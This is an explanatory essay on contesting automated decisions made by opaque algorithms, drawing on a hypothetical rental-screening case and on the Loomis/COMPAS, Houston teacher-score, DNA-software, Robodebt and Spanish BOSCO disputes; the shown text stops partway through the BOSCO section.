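# The right to contest a machine decision when the algorithm cannot be inspected

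## What it means to contest a machine decision

A person who contests an automated decision claims that a computer system got her case wrong and asks for a different result. Several jurisdictions give people this right for decisions that include credit, work, housing and public benefits. These computer systems range from a points table that fits on one page to statistical models that nobody can follow step by step, and the people they affect can rarely inspect either kind.

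In a hypothetical case, Marta applies to rent a flat, and the letting agency runs her application through a screening system. The agency tells her, without giving reasons, that she scored 55 and that it accepts applicants who score 70 or more. The inputs are the information the system received about her, such as her income and her record of paying rent, whether or not that information is true. The model is the procedure that turned the inputs into a score. The threshold is the agency's minimum score of 70, and the output is Marta's score together with the resulting refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the choice of threshold as an ethical one, because it determines which mistakes the decision maker is prepared to make. A lower threshold would let in more tenants who later fail to pay, and a higher one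 would turn away more who would have paid.

Either the decision subject or the reviewer may think the refusal is mistaken. Marta is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns. She knows what she earns, when she paid and why she moved, but nothing about the system. The reviewer is the person who may confirm or change the output. Here that is Tom, who works at the agency; elsewhere it may be a physician, a judge or a caseworker. Tom has power over the outcome, but he knows less about Marta's life and may see no more of the system than she does, since his screen also shows 55. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, distinguish experts from decision subjects because the two need different things. A tool for experts can let them explore the model and feed corrections back into it. A decision subject needs a way to appeal and enough information to use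 it, and it may not be appropriate for her to handle the system at all.

Contesting a decision, overriding an output, taking recourse and receiving an explanation are easy to confuse. Marta contests the decision if she writes to the agency that the refusal is wrong and asks it to accept her. Tom overrides the output if he lets her have the flat despite her score of 55. Marta takes recourse if she accepts the refusal, finds a better-paid job and applies again next year. She receives an explanation if the agency tells her that late payments lowered her score, whatever she then does with the information.

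According to Freiesleben and his co-authors, someone who seeks recourse trusts that the decision matches the facts and tries to change both, while someone who contests a decision believes the facts already supported a different one. Huang and Grote (2026) add in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse is cooperative, whereas contesting is adversarial. An institution that risks liability or a loss of trust has some incentive to hide its errors. Advice on how to do better next time can therefore be a poor answer to a complaint, because if the record is false, Marta would be changing her life to fit someone else's mistake.

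A person can receive an explanation and still be unable to contest the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes asking why a decision was made from asking whether it was correct. It gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She now understands the decision in a sense, but she cannot verify the score or produce evidence against it. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail: the person may get no reasons, have no evidence with which to test them, have nowhere to take her evidence, find a forum that has no criteria for success, or win and find that nobody corrects the record.

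Marta's challenge also depends on what she says is wrong. Lyons and her colleagues ask whether people should be able to challenge only the output, or also the inputs, the decision rules and the data used to build the model. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, writing in Pursuit (2021), raise the harder question of what grounds anyone has to object if an algorithm did exactly what its programmers told it to do. Freiesleben and colleagues develop one answer, which is to judge the decision by the decision maker's own aims. The agency wants tenants who pay, so if Marta would have paid, refusing her was a mistake by the agency's own standard, even if the software ran as its makers intended.

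### Hidden models and hidden inputs

In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the usual account of why people cannot see how a system works. The first source of opacity is secrecy, when a company or state keeps the model to itself. The second is lack of technical training, because most people could not understand the code even if they had it. The third is complexity, when a model that has learned from large amounts of data works in a way that does not match human reasoning, and even specialists cannot follow it. Disclosure would deal with the first and an expert helper with the second, but neither would do much about the third.

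All three explain why a person cannot trace the path from inputs to output. She may also not know what the inputs were: which facts the system used, or what values it held for them. The notation in Freiesleben, Meding and König's paper keeps the two kinds of ignorance apart. An applicant succeeds if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where τ is the threshold, x̃ stands for the values on file, and p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability that someone with those values will, say, repay a loan. The hat is there because the model only estimates that probability. The tilde is there because the file may differ from the truth. A decision can go wrong at either mark, and opacity of the model hides the first kind of error while opacity of the inputs hides the second.

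Suppose that Marta's agency publishes its model, and that it is very simple. Every applicant starts with 100 points. She loses 15 for each late rent payment in the past three years, 30 if her income is below three times the rent, and 15 if she has lived at her present address for less than a year. Marta has never paid late, earns enough, and moved eight months ago. By her own sum she has 85 points and should have the flat, so she can tell that the agency holds something false about her. She cannot tell what. Four different records would produce a score of 55:

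| Late payments on file | Income on file | Time at address on file | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | sufficient | a year or more | 45 |
| 2 | sufficient | under a year | 30 + 15 |
| 1 | too low | a year or more | 15 + 30 |
| 0 | too low | under a year | 30 + 15 |

If she complains that the sum is wrong, Tom can check it and find that it is right. She could send proof for each input if there were three, but if there were sixty, some of them bought from data suppliers and unknown to her, she could not do the sum herself, and the model's simplicity would not help her.

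Huang and Grote describe the same problem in a mortgage application. A bank's automated system refuses Aisha because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error, an incorrect formula or outdated records. An explanation would expose the error only if it mentioned the ratio and the figure she would have needed. They propose that the bank show her the record, ask whether it is correct, and run the application again if it is not. This works without anyone having to understand the model. But it can correct only facts on file, so it doesn't help an applicant whose best argument rests on something the bank never collected.

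Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards that a challenge might have to meet. Evidence may be enough to start a review, because it shows a serious possibility of error, or it may be enough to overturn the decision. Marta's 85 against the agency's 55 ought to meet the first standard, but it does not meet the second until somebody opens the file.

### Where the right came from

*Contestability and Law*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, cites two American precedents. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court sided with John Kelly, whose welfare payments New York City had stopped without a full hearing, and held that due process requires an opportunity to be heard. Two years later, the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare convened a committee on computerised records, which advocated in its report a right to correct inaccurate entries. The committee was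 concerned with the inputs to a decision, while the court was concerned with the decision itself. A hearing may be of little use to someone who does not know what she has to answer.

A 1995 European directive restricted decisions based solely on automatic processing, but authorities and courts scarcely enforced the rule, according to a case-law review by the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank. Cases increased after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in 2018. Its Article 22 includes a right to contest solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no human has a meaningful part. The legal study *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* treats this right as the article's core remedy and finds that it inherently requires transparency. Brazil's 2018 data protection law includes a right to request review, and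 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development included a right to contest in its recommendations on AI.

None of this specified what a challenge should look like. When the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban surveyed the field in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), regulators had yet to give meaningful guidance on the European right, and American proposals focused on governing whole systems in advance, through audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban argued for an individual right as well, modelled on due process, and described four archetypes that vary along two axes. One runs from rules, which fix in advance what must happen, to standards, which leave more to judgement. The other runs from procedure, meaning how a challenge proceeds, to substantive rights, meaning what the person is entitled to. In Marta's case, a procedural rule might require the agency to answer her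 within thirty days, while a substantive standard might entitle her to a fair assessment and leave a reviewer to decide what that means.

The Australian government's 2019 discussion paper on AI ethics made contestability a separate principle and called for an efficient process for people to challenge the use or output of an algorithm. The Melbourne researchers read the public submissions on the paper and found that many submitters asked who could contest a decision, what they could contest and how a review should run. Many also doubted the value of a principle that nobody could enforce.

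### The puzzle

Another difficulty would remain even if legislators answered all of those questions. Suppose the agency has tested its system on past tenants and found it right in 95 cases out of 100, and that Tom does worse with the same files. Marta is not an impartial judge of her own reliability. Either Tom or Marta might then reason as follows.

1. In cases like this one, the system is right more often than I am.
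2. I cannot see what it took into account here, or how it weighed it.
3. So nothing I can see marks this case out as one of its mistakes.
4. So I have no reason to think that it is wrong here.

The first step rests on a track record. Philosophers have argued over how far a record over many cases settles a single one when physicians use diagnostic software. The step has some support when applied to human reviewers. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a Psyche essay on appeals to a human, claims that adding human review even to a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. The essay also acknowledges that people can respond to new arguments and information in a way that a mechanical process cannot. The two claims are compatible, since a reviewer may add mistakes on average and still be the only one who can consider a fact that arrives late.

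The third step looks weaker, because the person may know something that sets her case apart. Huang and Grote imagine a patient, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model places at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The prediction rests on a sound pattern, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron often leads to fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is 95 per cent accurate, he has grounds for thinking that he is among the 5 per cent of cases it gets wrong. To see this, he must know a good deal of medicine and know that his diet drove the prediction. His objection loses much of its force if the model already took his diagnosis into account, and a person who cannot see the inputs cannot tell whether it did.

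One objection is that a right is no use to most people if only those who can inspect the system can use it. If the four-step argument is sound, only engineers at the company and experts with a court order have good reason to contest a decision. Marta has the right only on paper, even though legislators wrote it for people like her.

Stewart surveyed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. This is poor evidence that access causes success. The group without evidence is small, one researcher did all the coding, and Stewart himself says the association is almost certainly due to selection, since disputes that reach a court or a regulator are unusual. He also recorded partial access in borderline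 cases where the plaintiffs could state a specific, testable claim about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how good a case they already had.

Someone other than the decision subject can examine the decision. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that their capacity to contest depended on their dealings with officials and third parties. In a separate crowdsourced experiment, she found that explanations and appeal mechanisms made people see a process as fairer, but this does not show that they corrected its errors. Huang and Grote would give decision subjects a caseworker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. A caseworker might well spot the thalassemia, but if the hospital shows her only the prediction,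 she will not know whether the system had already taken it into account.

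## Secret scores in two American court cases

When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, Loomis could read much of his file, but the company that scored him kept the weighting secret. Marta had the opposite problem, because she knew the points table but could not see her file. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge may consider a score whose weighting is secret.

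### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge, Scott Horne, to consider them when sentencing him.

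Horne ordered a background report, which included a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. All three of Loomis's scores were high. The background report included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether anyone goes to prison, but the prosecutor urged Horne to use them in setting the sentence. In ruling out probation, Horne cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

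Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that Horne had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty or property. He said he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of offenders instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

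Loomis based his accuracy argument on two precedents about background reports. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had imposed the death penalty partly on information that the defence never saw. In *State v. Skaff* (1989), a Wisconsin appeals court applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties, because nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a report about him. Loomis said COMPAS put him in the same position, because he could not refute a bar chart without knowing how the program had weighed the factors behind it.

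The court rejected Loomis's claim, and no justice dissented. It reasoned that Judge Horne had seen nothing that Loomis had not, because both had the same copy of the assessment. The copy included 21 questions and answers about Loomis's past, which recorded, for instance, 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check these answers against his own knowledge and public records, and he could use other information to argue that the scores were wrong.

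### Correct answers and a hidden weighting

This reasoning addresses hidden inputs but not a hidden model. Suppose Marta's agency shows her the file but keeps the points table secret. The file is correct and shows no late payments, sufficient income and eight months at her address, yet her score is 55. The agency may take 45 points from anyone who has moved recently, or it may take 15 and a programming error may have removed the other 30. Both explanations fit everything she can see. She can prove that her file is accurate, which nobody disputes, but not that her score is wrong.

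Loomis could have challenged a false entry in his data. But if he had shown that he had 11 arrests instead of 12, nobody in the courtroom could have told him whether his risk scores would change. The scores also depended on data about other people, because COMPAS compares each defendant with a larger group. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the judge did not know whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

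The court also suggested that Loomis could point to facts the score had missed. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with the program in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the program did not take into account. But to make that argument, a defendant has to know what those circumstances are. Northpointe's guide mentions limited use of variables such as substance abuse. If a defendant has recently stopped drinking, neither he nor the judge can tell whether the score reflects this fully, partly or not at all.

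Secrecy also hindered the court. Loomis claimed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the program assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same sex. The justices upheld the use of gender for the sake of accuracy without establishing which account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". Stewart attributes this phrase to the court as a whole in his survey. Abrahamson recalled that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the program worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

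### Whether a warning helps the judge

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores within limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. But the court did allow judges to use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. It is hard to see how a judge could do this without using the scores to decide who goes to prison.

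The court also required a written warning in every background report that contains a COMPAS assessment. It must tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
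- The comparison group is a national sample, nobody has completed a study to validate the program for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed the program for corrections departments, and sentencing was not its purpose.

The justices expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. They cited no study of whether such warnings work, and Horne had sentenced Loomis without most of them. The warnings give a judge reason to trust every score less, but they don't indicate whether a particular score is too high or too low, or by how much. Two defendants with the same score would get the same warning even if a software fault had produced one of the scores. The warnings may still stop a judge from treating a score as a fact about the defendant, which has some value.

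Two justices tried to strengthen the safeguard. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. Her proposal would make the warning harder to skip, but a judge who followed it would still not know how COMPAS weighs its factors.

The duty to give independent reasons offers more protection, because an appeals court can examine those reasons. But reasons that would justify a sentence without the score can still overlap with it. Horne later explained that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings. The scores rest largely on criminal history, which he had already considered. If they mostly restated that history, they added little evidence, and any extra confidence they gave him came from counting the same arrests twice. Because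 the weighting was secret, he could not tell how much new information the score contained.

### Teachers who could not reproduce their scores

The second case came from a school district that had made a secret score a ground for dismissal. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerns EVAAS, a program that the company SAS licensed to the district. It produces "value-added" scores, which are meant to show how much a teacher has contributed to her students' progress. The software compares the average growth in her students' test results with the state average for the same grade or course, and then divides the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

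index = value-added score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands. Suppose a teacher's students fell 3 points short of average growth and the standard error was 1.5. Her index would be exactly −2, which is in the second-lowest band. If a wrongly recorded test result made the shortfall 3.1 points, her index would be about −2.07, which is in the lowest band. An expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, but the district placed them in different bands.

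In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of retaining no more than 15 per cent of the teachers whom it rated ineffective based on these scores, and it evaluated principals on their progress towards that goal. Over three school years it removed 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 per cent of these teachers. The union's president identified 12 members with permanent contracts whom the district had moved to dismiss over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted other posts before any dismissal proceedings took place.

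SAS withheld its algorithms and software from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not audit the scores it received. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. The district conceded that no one could reproduce a score from this information. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did, but also failed to reproduce a score.

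The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur, but it would not correct them promptly. In a published answer to teachers, it said that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which might alter everyone else's report. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found the possible effect on other reports more worrying than the cost. If every score depended on the others, a teacher could verify hers only with the data behind all of them. Unlike Loomis, she could not even check the inputs to her score.

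Texas law already entitled a teacher facing dismissal to a hearing at which she could cross-examine witnesses and present evidence. Smith doubted that this was enough, because precedent required the district to state its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error in them. He relied mainly on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. They had been told about the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the appeals court held that they needed a chance to test the samples themselves.

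The district objected that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed that the company could keep them. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers' other claims failed because they raised a different issue. For the procedural claim, a score was accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly, by its own method and from the right data. Whether that method measured good teaching was a separate matter, and the Constitution requires little on that point. Governments may use crude methods if these are rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith also found the policy clear enough, since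 teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. He rejected an equal protection claim about pressure on supervisors to align their classroom ratings with the scores, because he did not think the practice classified teachers. On this reasoning, a district may dismiss teachers using a poor measure as long as the teachers can check that it was applied correctly.

Smith refused to dismiss the procedural claim before trial but made no final finding against the district. The two sides settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to use the method (Education Week, 2017). According to a statement published by the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standard in Smith's ruling.

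### The three-factor test

American courts often use the test from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person is due. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a state agency decided he was no longer disabled. He claimed a right to a hearing before the payments ended, like the one welfare recipients had won in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

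Eldridge lost because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, eligibility decisions relied mostly on routine medical reports, and hearings on demand would have been expensive. The court also noted that recipients could see all the information the agency relied on, learn its reasons, and reply. Eldridge had done so to dispute a description of his back condition. The ruling therefore does not support both denying a hearing and withholding the evidence.

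Neither later court worked through all three factors. Smith quoted the one about error and safeguards, and the Wisconsin justices cited the case only while describing *Skaff*. If only the interest at stake mattered, Loomis would have had the better claim, because he faced years in prison while the teachers faced losing their jobs.

The risk of error, by contrast, makes the teachers' case for access stronger than Loomis's. A teacher dismissed because of her score could lose her job to a miscalculation that no hearing would reveal, so being able to verify the score would have been very valuable to her. Access to the weighting could have helped Loomis only if the score affected his sentence, and Horne said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. If that is right, opening up COMPAS could not have prevented a wrong sentence in this case.

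The burden on government was modest in Houston, because the district could stop using the scores without disclosing anything and had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. A new sentencing hearing for Loomis would also have been a small burden, but a rule against hidden weightings would have taken away a tool Wisconsin had used statewide since 2012. As an intermediate safeguard, the court could have let a defence expert examine the program under a confidentiality order.

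### Why the results differed

Smith distinguished the Wisconsin case in a footnote, saying that the score there had not determined the outcome. This is the most important difference between the cases, but the evidence for it is mixed. At sentencing, Horne listed the risk assessment among his reasons, and he gave his assurance only after Loomis had challenged him. Nobody can check what sentence he would have given without the assessment. But Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. In Houston, about three quarters of the teachers rated ineffective kept their jobs each year, which somewhat supports the district's claim that the score was only one factor. Smith gave more weight to its stated policy, and he did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define ineffectiveness.

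The two cases also differed in their other evidence. Loomis's record of arrests and failed supervision did not depend on COMPAS. Houston's appraisals included classroom observations, but the teachers presented evidence that supervisors had to align those observations with the value-added scores, and Smith found a genuine dispute on this point. If the teachers were right, the observations were not independent of the scores.

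Neither Loomis nor the Houston teachers could recompute a score. The teachers' expert had tried and failed, and their employer admitted that they could not succeed. The Wisconsin judgment reports no such attempt, and the court accepted a check of the answers in place of a check of the calculation. The different burdens of proof also mattered. Loomis wanted to undo a sentence already imposed and had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on something improper. The teachers, who wanted to stop a policy, needed only enough evidence at that stage to justify a trial.

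The best defence of the Wisconsin ruling is that banning secret scores may leave defendants subject to a judge's own weighting of the evidence, which nobody can inspect either. The justices observed that judges and corrections officers had often decided on treatment and supervision by intuition or habit. A ban would also have hurt defendants whose low scores might keep them out of prison. This defence is stronger for Loomis's sentence than for the general rule, because when the other evidence is evenly balanced, a score could tip the decision and the judge could still write down independent reasons for it.

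The best argument for the Houston ruling is that a hearing is close to useless when the main evidence is a number that neither side can check. A teacher can cross-examine a principal, which answers the district's possible objection that nobody can recompute a principal's opinion of a lesson either. Stewart makes the general point that algorithms, unlike human decision makers, give no testimony. The ruling is less convincing as a general demand for replication, because a method may have proved reliable over many trials even though the person it affects cannot repeat the calculation.

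### DNA software in 2025 and 2026

Courts have recently faced that problem with programs that estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, a man charged with unlawful possession of a firearm challenged results from one such program, TrueAllele. He argued that he should have had its source code to test it himself. The National Law Review reports that the judges considered the existing independent testing sufficient. According to FindLaw, the record contained dozens of validation studies and showed a very low rate of false positives.

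Other courts have reached similar results. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, says a Georgia trial court refused access to the code in February 2026. It also counts more than fifty rulings that admitted the software and nine appeals that upheld it, though the company has an obvious interest in the tally.

Testing is a better substitute for inspection here than it would have been in Houston. A laboratory can mix samples from known people and see whether the software identifies them, but nobody has a list of teachers' true effectiveness to test EVAAS against. The legal question is also narrower, because a judge who admits DNA results decides only that the method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the results, which the defence can still dispute at trial. But good test results over many samples do not rule out a fault in a particular analysis, which was the controllers' complaint in *Banks*.

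In 2016, a federal judge ordered access to New York City's own DNA program, and the examination revealed a flaw that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order, which keeps the code confidential. In its opinion, available on Justia, the court reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to conceal evidence from a defendant. It also noted that an earlier review of a breathalyser's code had found significant errors.

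In a later case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), the defence was able to review the code of STRmix, a rival program, but the judge in the Superior Court of New Jersey refused to exclude its results. Caneiro's lawyers had argued in their brief that their review was limited and could not replace independent validation.

In 2025, a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence in *United States v. Johnston* for reasons that had little to do with secret code. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers about its brief supporting the defendant on appeal, attributes the ruling partly to gaps in the laboratory's capability and partly to the government's failure to give it necessary facts. The analysis was unusually difficult because six biological relatives had used the same comforter.

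## Benefit systems whose rules claimants could not check

The programs in the DNA cases perform statistics that few lawyers could follow even with the code. Benefit systems are often much simpler. They apply fixed rules about income or household size, which a claimant could work through by hand if an official told her what they were. If she cannot check the result, somebody has chosen not to show her the rule or the reasons. Courts in Australia, Spain and South Africa have heard cases about such systems, and claimants lacked something different in each country.

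### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare. The Department of Human Services developed it, and a minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. It covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to a catalogue summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the commission, describes the core of the calculation in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

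1. The department took a person's income for a whole year from tax data.
2. It divided this figure by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. It compared the average with the income she had reported in each fortnight when she was on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it treated the difference as income she had not declared and claimed back the benefit she should not have received.

Suppose a student, Leila, works for 13 fortnights and earns 2,000 dollars in each, or 26,000 dollars in total. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing, claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. The department divides 26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those when she had no work.

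To see what this does to her benefit, take some invented rates. The full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, and the department deducts 50 cents for every dollar of income above 200. On an income of 1,000 dollars, Leila would be due

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 200 dollars.

She received 600 dollars a fortnight, so the department claims back 400 dollars for each of 13 fortnights, a total of 5,200 dollars, although she owes nothing. Another claimant, Sam, earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year and hid it while he was on benefit. The calculation produces the same result for both of them.

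| | Leila | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight off benefit | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight on benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
| Income reported while on benefit | 0 | 0 |
| Annual income in the tax data | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Debt by averaging | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Debt actually owed | 0 | 5,200 |

The tax data are correct for both of them, so checking the inputs would not reveal the mistake. The department knew how much Leila had earned but not when. Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the department's method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

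Officials had used averaging and checked tax data for mismatches before Robodebt. BTW Media, a small trade outlet, says Robodebt differed in its scale, its online process and the work it expected of recipients. A mismatch is a sensible reason to ask someone a question, since some people are like Sam. In the terms Huang and Grote use for challenges, a mismatch might justify starting a review, but the department used it to decide the outcome.

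### What a claimant needed in order to object

Leila needs to know that the department averaged her income, and she needs payslips showing when she earned it, but she doesn't need the source code. If she didn't know about the averaging, she might reread her old reports, find them correct, and have no idea where the extra 1,000 dollars a fortnight came from. Once she knows, she can simply object that she earned all the money before she claimed.

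Someone who received a demand in 2016 might have needed payslips from 2010 or 2011 to contest it, perhaps from several casual jobs with employers who had since closed. According to BTW Media, the scheme expected recipients to enter their past pay or get records from employers, and if they did not, the system could use the average instead. A lost payslip could therefore count against a claimant, even though it was no evidence that she had earned anything while on benefit.

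The burden of proof determines who loses money when records are missing. Among 100 people with the same mismatch, 60 might be like Leila and 40 like Sam, with records surviving for half of each group. If claimants must disprove the debt, the 30 honest people without payslips each pay 5,200 dollars. If the department must prove it and can get only the same records, no honest people pay, but 20 people like Sam keep money they owe. Both rules produce mistakes, but the first puts the loss on people poor enough to have claimed benefit, while the second puts it on the treasury.

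The department has good reason to ask Leila about her working life, since she knows it better than any official does and asking her is cheaper than writing to every employer. But that doesn't justify treating her silence as an admission, especially when the only evidence against her fits an innocent history as well as a dishonest one.

Recipients kept a formal right of review, and some used it successfully. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many decisions. Whiteford says he warned about the method in 2017, but the scheme still ran until 2019. A claimant could win at the tribunal while the department kept making the same calculation for everyone else, including people who paid because they did not know there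 was anything to dispute.

### The Royal Commission and the settlements

The commission published its final report in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes it as calling Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and concluding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The commission also criticised the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman, two of the bodies that should have protected the public from such a scheme. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the commission linked the scheme to at least three known suicides.

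Victims and the law firm Gordon Legal started a class action in 2019. According to TRT World, the government settled in 2020 on terms covering 400,000 people, who were to get A$112 million in compensation, more than A$720 million for debts the government had unlawfully claimed from them, and A$400 million for unlawful demands. TRT World also reports that the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion. This is far more than the debts the settlement refunded, so the figure may include money the government demanded but never collected.

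The claimants went back to court after the commission uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A court approved this second settlement in June 2026, and SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion (*Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation, and in September the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that funded the class action has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

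### A Spanish program that gave no reasons

Robodebt used a bad rule. In Spain the rule was public and nobody in the case disputed it, but applicants could not tell whether the government's software followed it. The bono social is a discount on electricity, worth 35 per cent of the energy charge for vulnerable consumers and 50 per cent for the severely vulnerable. A royal decree sets the conditions. Most applicants need an income below a threshold, which depends on household size and rises for circumstances such as disability. Large families and some pensioners qualify whatever they earn.

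People apply for the benefit through their electricity supplier, which enters their details in BOSCO, a government program that checks them against official databases and shows whether the applicant meets the conditions. The supplier must follow the result and cannot see the data behind it. Applicants can complain to the consumer services, but they are not given reasons for a refusal. The Spanish Supreme Court's judgment on BOSCO, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), describes this procedure and adds that Spain's data protection authority classed the program's results as automated individual decisions in 2024.

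Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public institutions, found that the program wrongly refused the discount to widows and asked large families for a consent that the law did not require. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential recipients had the discount, when the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals, so these figures do not show how often the software was wrong.

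Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code in September 2018. The ministry did not answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property. The ministry then handed over one document describing what BOSCO does and how, and another listing typical applicants with the result BOSCO should give for each. Civio sued for the code and lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2024.

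### The arguments over the source code

The state's lawyers argued in court that an applicant who disagrees with a refusal has to show that she meets the legal conditions, not that the program malfunctioned, so a judge can compare her circumstances with the decree and ignore the software. This argument applies to every case in this field. The first court to hear the BOSCO case accepted it and added that the two documents already showed how the program worked.

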